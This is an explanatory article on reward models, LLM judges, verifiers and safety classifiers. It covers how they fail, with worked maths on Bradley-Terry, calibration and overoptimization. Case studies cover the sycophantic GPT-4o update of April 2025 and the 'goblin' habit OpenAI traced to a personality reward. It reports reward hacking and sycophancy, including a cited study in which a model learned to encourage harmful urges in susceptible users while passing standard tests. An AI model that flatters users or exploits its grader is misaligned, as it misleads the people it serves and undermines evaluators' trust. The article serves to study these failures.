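# Classifier failures in reward models, LLM judges and safety classifiers

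## How reward models, judges and safety classifiers work, and four ways classifiers fail

A large language model is trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, its developers turn it into an assistant, which requires grading far more responses than people could grade by hand. The developers therefore delegate most of the grading to other programs: reward models, LLM judges (language models instructed to grade) and verifiers. Guard models do the related job of labeling text as safe or unsafe. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

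Reward models, LLM judges and safety classifiers are all classifiers or close relatives of classifiers, and statisticians have known for decades how classifiers fail. A classifier can report too much or too little confidence, rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the answer, learn from wrong labels, or make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. When a classifier grades a policy's outputs, its errors enter the training signal, and the policy may average them away, copy them or exaggerate them. The cases that follow all use the definitions and mathematics below.

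### What the graders take in and put out

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the policy produces two answers. A reward model takes in the prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, say 1.3. This score has no unit and means little until it can be compared with the other answer's score, say 0.3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, describes an outcome reward model as one that assigns a single scalar to the whole problem and solution without examining the intermediate reasoning.

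An LLM judge takes in the prompt, one or more answers and often a rubric, which is a list of criteria. It puts out text, and a program extracts the verdict from that text. The judge in Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives the conversation so far, the latest request and two candidate responses. It first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score, then ranks the pair. A judge that supplies rewards during training usually carries the label "generative reward model", because its grade comes at the end of generated text. Where there is a rubric, the reward is typically a weighted sum. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it as

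r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response, s the score on one criterion c and w that criterion's weight.

A verifier marks a response correct or incorrect. The rug question has no verifier, but a sum or a programming exercise does. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, which describes an ideal verifier. Actual verifiers are programs that compare a final answer with a stored one, test suites that run the policy's code, or LLM judges. They can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

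A guard model takes in a prompt, a response or both, and labels the text safe or unsafe. A false positive is harmless text that it flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it passes. Developers set the threshold that trades one error against the other, and some accept more false positives to reduce false negatives. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Fable's classifiers will continue to block some benign requests, because the company wanted a wider safety margin against cyberattacks. Toxicity classifiers such as Google's Perspective API, which came before guard models and are usually smaller, score how offensive a text is.

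Statisticians call a model *generative* if it estimates the probability of the text itself, and *discriminative* if it estimates the probability of a label given the text. The policy is generative. The graders are discriminative, because they estimate how good, correct or safe an answer is and don't need to estimate how likely it is to occur. This includes the "generative" reward model, which is named for the critique it writes, but the policy receives only its verdict, a label for text it didn't write. A verifier made of a few lines of code is an extreme case, with no learned parameters and no probabilities other than 0 and 1.

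The distinction matters because a discriminative model is trained only to separate the labels in its training data. It can use any feature that separates them, even one that a careful person would not use.

### The Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression

People find it hard to score a response on an absolute scale in the same way twice, and much easier to choose the better of two. Preference data therefore consist of pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. To turn such pairs into scores, developers borrow a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

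P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same margin adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the sum.

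Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability of a "yes" as σ(w·z), where z is a list of features and w a list of weights. A reward model's reward can be written as w·φ(y), where φ(y) is the network's last-layer output for response y. The difference between two rewards is then w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), so the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on φ(A) − φ(B). It has no intercept, because swapping A and B has to turn a probability of p into 1 − p. The last step is ordinary logistic regression, but the network learns φ as well as w, and most of the model's power and difficulty comes from learning φ.

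Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels anything the two responses have in common, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt. The reward model gives weight to any feature that tends to differ between preferred and rejected responses. If annotators' preferred answers happen to be longer, the model rewards length, even if length isn't why annotators preferred them.

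### What developers report using in 2026

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training. Plain reward models, which output a single number, have become less common.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has dropped the scalar reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), simple rule-based verifiers and test cases are enough for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Harder-to-check tasks traditionally required a scalar reward model and a lot of human annotation. For these, DeepSeek now prepares training data with rubrics and has a generative reward model grade the responses. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so one network writes and grades the answers, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together. DeepSeek says this produces highly robust scoring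 from a small set of human annotations. But because the judge and policy share weights, they probably share some blind spots.

Nvidia moved in the same direction earlier. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the grader to score well without doing the task well. Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as a grader, using human preference data and synthetic safety data. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company released the grader alongside the policy.

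Some developers combine several kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, uses rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models together because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Scalar models give low-variance signals, but the model being trained can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative models are harder to exploit in this way but noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the company StepFun, uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, the model-based verifiers beat a simple answer-matching program by 2.0% on average. For tasks with no checkable answer, it uses a generative reward model to compare each response with a fixed reference response.

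*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses rewards from an LLM judge and from verifier code, mixed nine to one. The judge scores each output from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and its reward is the mean score times five. The verifier code covers only part of the data and awards 0 or 25. It serves as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking.

The large American laboratories describe their graders more briefly. Anthropic says that crowd workers select preferred responses and that reinforcement learning rewards may come from an LLM grader or a deterministic check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "grading during reinforcement learning" among the sources of the model's better alignment but doesn't describe the graders.

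### Four failures and how to measure them

A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose an image classifier screens 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. It gives 100 of them a 90% probability of pneumonia, and 70 of those patients have it. It gives the other 900 a 10% probability, and 90 of those patients have it. The 10% predictions match the observed rate, but the 90% predictions are 20 percentage points too high.

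Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Here it is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and here it is 0.106. Lower is better for both, but they can rank classifiers differently. A classifier that gave every patient the overall rate of 16% would be useless to a doctor because it wouldn't distinguish between patients. Its calibration error would be zero, better than the 0.02 here, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.134.

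A Bradley-Terry reward model can be checked for calibration too, since the difference between two rewards implies a probability. Among pairs whose rewards differ by 2, the higher-reward response should be preferred 88% of the time. Rule-based rewards can't be checked this way because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out, they do not inherently provide calibrated probabilities.

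A *spurious feature* correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't make the response better. In the textbook example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training photographs stood on grass and the camels on sand. An ordinary test set has the same backgrounds, so it won't reveal the problem. The usual measure is accuracy after the feature is changed. If the classifier scores 95% on ordinary photographs and 60% when the backgrounds are swapped, 35 points of its accuracy depended on the background. For text, the equivalent test uses counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one attribute.

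Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, list the spurious features that researchers have documented in reward models: response length, agreement with the user's stated views whether or not they are correct, certain keywords, and social biases in the annotations. Their formal standard is invariance, meaning that the reward should stay the same if only the spurious feature were changed. They prove that, under assumptions that include linear rewards, one can recover the sound features without knowing the spurious ones in advance, provided that annotators differ enough in what sways them. But statistics on the labels cannot distinguish a spurious feature that sways every annotator from a sound one, so someone has to decide, using information from outside the data, that flattery, for example, should not count.

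*Label noise* means training labels that differ from the judgment the data were meant to record, and the noise rate is the share of such labels. If a typist enters 500 of 10,000 handwritten digits wrongly, the noise rate is 5%. If the errors are random, a classifier with enough data can still learn the digits well, because the right label outnumbers the wrong ones for every shape. If all 500 errors are sevens with a crossbar entered as ones, the classifier will learn to label crossed sevens as ones. The noise rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Noise in test labels also distorts measured accuracy, since a perfect classifier scores 95% when 5% of the test labels are wrong.

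The true label is harder to define for preferences. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model as the annotator, so the "true" order of any two responses was known. When 300,000 labels were drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of them differed from that order. Many pairs were close in reward, and for close pairs the Bradley-Terry model gives each response a nearly equal chance of being preferred, so the labels differed from the true order without any annotator being careless.

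The fourth failure is *unequal errors across groups*. Suppose a spam filter checks 1,000 honest emails, 900 from native English speakers and 100 from people who learned English later. It blocks 45 emails from the native speakers and 20 from the others, so its false positive rate is 5% for the first group and 20% for the second. Someone who sees only the overall rate of 6.5% could think the filter is acceptable. Error rates should therefore be measured for each group, with false positives and false negatives counted separately, because a filter can be either too harsh or too lenient on a group.

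One fault can fit several of these descriptions. If the filter blocks second-language writers because unusual phrasing was common in the spam it was trained on, the phrasing is a spurious feature that causes the 15-point gap.

### Three routes from grader to policy

The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that exaggerates every difference tenfold will select the same response as a calibrated one.

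Selection still changes the distribution of responses that users see. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses from the new distribution. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed. For best-of-n selection, the conventional formula gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 samples and only 8.0 for 8,192.

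Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual objective, in the form that *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* gives, is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, such as the model after supervised fine-tuning:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact optimum:

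π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. To see why, substitute π_opt into the objective and rearrange. For a single prompt, J(π) turns out to equal β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and vanishes only when π equals π_opt.

The two answers about the rug had rewards of 1.3 and 0.3. If they are the only possible answers and the reference policy gives them equal probability, then with β = 1 the optimal policy favors the first by e to 1, or 73% to 27%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because the factor exp(10/β) multiplies both every response's weight and Z(x), so it cancels. This is fortunate, because comparisons can't determine that constant.

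Doubling both rewards changes the split to 88% to 12%, exactly as halving β would. The scale of the rewards therefore matters here, unlike in best-of-n selection, which is how miscalibration can affect the policy. If a reward model's differences are all twice too large, a developer could correct for this by raising β. But if the model is overconfident on some prompts and not on others, no single β will correct the error on all of them. The exponential is also steep. At β = 0.1, the original difference of 1 gives odds of about 22,000 to one.

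Training only approaches this optimum, in small steps. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for these steps, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports using it for its specialist models. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. *GLM-5* gives the formula for this subtraction in its own group-based training on agent tasks. If two of eight solutions pass the verifier, the mean is 0.25. The two that pass get +0.75 and become more likely, while the six that fail get −0.25 and become less likely. As before, a constant added to all eight rewards cancels when the mean is subtracted.

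The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Doubling the rewards then has no effect on this part of the update, but small differences are amplified. If eight responses are equally good and the grader scores the longer ones very slightly higher, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes that difference affect the update as much as a large one would.

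The KL penalty is optional, and the runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* did not use it. As the penalty's coefficient β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the main remaining limit on optimization is the amount of training.

In the third route, classifiers act earlier, by filtering the training data. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it uses safety classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive material out of the training data, and Anthropic lists classification among its filtering methods. A filter multiplies the frequency of each kind of text by its chance of surviving, so the threshold and any unequal error rates both affect the mix that remains. If the spam filter from the earlier example cleaned a training set in which second-language writers had contributed 10% of the harmless text,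 their share would fall to 8.6%. This loss is modest and happens once, whereas reinforcement learning can apply the same grader's bias at every step.

### A spurious feature in the best of sixteen

A small example shows how selection amplifies a bias. Let every response have a quality q and a spurious feature s, for instance a cheerful tone that does nothing for the reader. Across the policy's responses both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. The reward model gets quality right and adds a half-weight for cheer:

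r = q + 0.5·s

By ordinary standards this is a decent reward model. Given two random responses, it picks the better one 85% of the time.

Suppose we now draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The variance of r is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118. The largest of 16 independent standard normal draws averages 1.766, so the winner's reward averages 1.766 × 1.118 = 1.97. For normal variables, the expected value of s given r is Cov(s, r)/Var(r) × r. The winner's expected cheer is therefore 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 times its reward, or 0.79, and its expected quality is 1/1.25 = 0.8 times its reward, or 1.58.

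The selected responses are 1.58 standard deviations better than average and 0.79 standard deviations more cheerful, although nobody wanted cheer and the policy had no tendency toward it. A grader without this bias would have selected responses 1.77 standard deviations better than average. Selecting from more samples raises both quality and cheer, in a fixed ratio of two to one. With 1,000 samples instead of 16, quality reaches 2.90 and cheer 1.45.

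The KL-regularized optimum behaves in the same way. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) shifts the mean of quality by 1/β and the mean of the feature by 0.5/β. When the KL divergence is 1.84, the same as for best-of-16 selection, these shifts are 1.71 and 0.86.

Suppose instead that the second term were pure noise, drawn anew each time the grader scores a response. The highest-scoring of 16 responses would again have a quality of 1.58, so in a single selection a random error lowers quality as much as a systematic one. Over many updates, the policy can learn to be cheerful because cheer earns the extra half-point every time. It can't learn from a random error, which does not depend on the response once its true quality is fixed and should average out over enough samples.

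### Reward overoptimization

In this example, quality never falls however strong the selection is, but in practice it can. Suppose the feature is length, and readers tolerate a little padding, but their annoyance grows with the square of its length. As optimization pressure increases, the gain in quality grows linearly while the harm from padding grows quadratically, so at some point each further increase in reward makes the answers worse. Researchers call this *reward overoptimization*.

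Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the classic measurement of reward model overoptimization in 2022. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold reward. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, gold reward first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy and then declined.

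What the 2022 study left open was how the amount of preference data enters. Aouad and colleagues have since derived an upper limit. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with divergence K, trained on M comparisons, can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms come from separate arguments. A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on the best responses, whatever it has learned about them, and this gives the K. The logarithm comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the labels carry no information about any others, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only like the square root of a logarithm.

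The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons increased from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold reward achieved with the smallest proxy closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), but a straight line fitted much worse (R² = 0.571). With randomly drawn labels, the fit was looser but the trend was the same.

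Neither study shows how people would have rated the responses, because both used a model to define what was good. The later one also selected and reweighted existing samples rather than training a policy. With those reservations, collecting more comparisons seems unlikely to solve the problem, since five hundred times as many raise the square root of log M by only about 40%. More data of the same kind also won't correct a preference for padding that the annotators share.

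## Agreement with the user: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means affirming what a user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else. By April 27 OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

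### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI admitted in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explains that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

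OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined, and that the user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives the weights of the rewards or reports a training run with one change left out, so the thumbs reward is only the main suspected cause, and the size of its contribution is unknown.

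Later evidence makes the remark about memory more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, the profile raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, but they show that stored information about a user can increase sycophancy without any change to the reward.

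### How a model of approval learns flattery

OpenAI did not describe how it turned thumbs into a reward, but Meta has published two similar systems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a response gets the label 1 if the user gave it a "love" reaction and 0 otherwise. A classifier learns to predict the label, and its output joins separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained similar classifiers on thumbs-up reactions to Meta's social chatbots, with the loss

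loss = −[s·log σ(u(x, y)) + (1 − s)·log(1 − σ(u(x, y)))]

where s is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and u is the classifier's score for response y to prompt x. This is ordinary logistic regression on single responses. Unlike in a Bradley-Terry comparison, nothing cancels, so the classifier can use whatever goes with a thumbs-up, including the topic and the user's mood.

Nie and colleagues found that their classifiers relied on the sentiment of earlier turns and on the type of task, because some tasks attract more thumbs-up than others. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifiers came to favor flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the ChatGPT incident. GRPO would remove part of the problem, because it compares responses to the same prompt, and a bonus they all receive cancels out. But a bonus for sounding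 like a warm goodbye would remain, because some responses in the group are warmer than others.

In most conversations, people approve of the better answer because the code runs or the recipe works. When they ask about their own plans or writing, they may approve more of praise than of an accurate assessment. A classifier trained on all these conversations learns both patterns.

Suppose a user wants to quit a job and open a bakery with savings that cover six weeks' rent, and asks what the assistant thinks. A candid answer points out the problem with the rent, and a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The primary reward is 0.8 for the candid answer and 0.5 for the flattering one. The approval classifier predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the total reward is primary + w·approval, the ranking depends on w:

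| Weight w on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

The order reverses at w = 0.6, where the flattering answer's lead in approval, 0.5w, equals the candid answer's lead of 0.3 in the primary reward. Two changes can also reverse the order together even if neither does so alone. At w = 0.4, adding the approval reward alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Suppose another training change raises the flattering answer's primary reward to 0.65. Without the approval reward, the candid answer still wins by 0.80 to 0.65. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 1.01 to 0.96, so a developer who tested each change separately would miss the reversal.

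The optimal policy favors whichever answer the reward ranks higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the two answers equal probability, it chooses the candid answer 95% of the time under the primary reward alone, but the flattering one 88% of the time when w = 1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general condition. Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief. Optimization changes this probability by

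p·(1 − p)·(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

where m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting responses, and Z is the normalizing constant from before. If the reference policy almost never agrees with the false belief, p is close to 0 and agreement hardly increases unless the gap in reward is large. And because the averages are exponential, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase agreement even when correcting responses score higher on average.

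### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch, and the offline evaluations generally looked good. In the A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The tests therefore measured much the same approval that the new reward was built on. In the bakery example, the shift from 95% candid to 88% flattering would raise the expected thumbs-up rate from 42% to 84% and lower the average primary reward from 0.79 to 0.54. Testing on more users would only have measured the apparent improvement more precisely.

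No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some human testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite their unease because the numbers were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

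A standard sycophancy evaluation might not have caught the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs, and some of them gave higher ratings when it encouraged them. Even when those users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before training.

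That policy could identify susceptible users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examined training on user satisfaction when the user's type is hidden from the policy. The policy became more likely to endorse users who were at fault, but it could still distinguish them from users who were not. Because it had lowered its standard for everyone, a test of whether a model can distinguish the two groups would not detect the problem.

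### Whether preference data and reward models favor agreement

Researchers had warned well before the incident that human preferences can favor agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

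Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. The 45% figure is more informative because the bare corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. Best-of-n selection with the Claude 2 preference model reduced two forms of sycophancy, but some forms increased during reinforcement learning against it.

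Users are often right, so counting all agreement as sycophancy overstates the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore graded the validity of users' claims as well as the agreeableness of responses. They subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

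Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, as people do when they press a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest in such cases, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will prefer the answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

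Recent reward models still show the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested each of five reward models on questions for which it gave the correct option the highest reward when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The highest rate came from an older model, but a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt that contained a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

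The effect of training on policies is smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO against LLM judges whose rubrics either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness. The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, yet the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The gap was 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000. The researchers chose these 20 values because they seemed likely to produce the effect. For 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

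Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They ran three benchmarks on successive checkpoints of three open model families. After supervised fine-tuning and before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences may have entered through that data.

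These findings concern where sycophancy first comes from. The GPT-4o incident was a sudden change between two versions of a model that had already been through post-training, so the usual level of sycophancy after fine-tuning can't explain it. New fine-tuning examples could explain it, since OpenAI's updates include fresh post-training. This is another reason to treat OpenAI's explanation as tentatively as the company does.

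### Did the approval model make a mistake?

A classifier that predicts thumbs-up should give a high score to responses that users would give a thumbs-up. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, its high score is correct, and OpenAI's mistake was to reward approval. Shapira and colleagues take this view of preference data in general, and describe sycophancy as a property of the preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. On this view, agreement with the user is a spurious feature only if the thumbs-up was meant to record quality rather than approval.

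The A/B tests support this reading, because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Fein and colleagues compared reward models with the correct answers, not with the choices human raters would have made, so their results don't settle the question. The goodbyes in Meta's data, however, look like a real classifier error. A thumbs-up after "have a good night" probably expresses satisfaction with the whole conversation, and adding the same words to a bad conversation would not earn one. A developer could separate the two explanations by adding praise to randomly chosen answers, changing nothing else, and measuring the thumbs-up rate. If the rate rose as much as the classifier predicted, the classifier would be right and the target wrong. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports such an experiment. Given the A/B results, the wrong target probably explains more of this incident than classifier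 error does.

If the classifier was wrong, better data should help, such as pairs of answers that differ only in their praise, or ratings balanced across the stages of a conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend reweighting preference data so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. Repairing a finished reward model looks harder. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponded to a bias. This worked for length, but for agreement they could not reduce support for wrong answers without also reducing support for right ones or accepting other drawbacks.

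If the target was wrong, more thumbs data would only help the model predict the wrong target more accurately. The developer has to change the target or limit its influence. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help if people tire of flattery, but some may not. Nie and colleagues chose not to use their thumbs-up classifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, and kept it only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning data. One of their releases had also shown that too much optimization can do harm even when the reward model is trained on preferences. The reward model scored that release above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user traffic, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep this win rate below 65%.

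A developer can also penalize agreement directly. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) measured sycophancy from a reward model's activations and subtracted that measure from the reward. Optimizing against the adjusted reward reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreement with a false belief that keeps training from increasing such agreement. In the notation used here, it is β·log(m_agree/m_correct), or zero if that is negative. They note that any practical detector of such agreement will make errors that the policy can exploit. Even with a perfect detector, the smallest penalty only prevents an increase and does not reduce agreement below its starting level. In the bakery example with w = 1, it is 0.2, which cancels the flattering answer's lead and returns the policy to the even split it started from. Making the policy candid 95% of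 the time again would take a penalty of 0.5.

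## Goblins in ChatGPT: a word habit that one reward spread across models

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the increase didn't look alarming at the time. The increase became much larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated the cause. It published its findings on April 29, 2026, in *Where the goblins came from*.

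In the GPT-4o incident, the suspected reward came from ordinary users' ratings. The reward that led ChatGPT to mention goblins applied only to an optional conversation style, but the habit also appeared in other conversations and in a later model that never offered that style.

### The audit that found the reward

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt's request for playful language explained some of this. But the words had become more common over several releases, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

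OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to audit responses that models had written during reinforcement learning. The audit compared how reward signals scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to responses containing either word.

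Comparing responses to the same task prevents differences between tasks from creating a misleading link between goblins and reward. Fantasy stories, for example, might contain more goblins and earn higher rewards than tax questions even if the word made no difference. But responses to the same task can still differ in other ways that affect their scores. For example, a reward might give one point for a playful metaphor and ignore creatures. If every response with a goblin contained such a metaphor and 40% of the others did, the goblin responses would score 0.6 points higher on average. OpenAI could have isolated the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same responses and scoring them again, but the report doesn't describe such a test.

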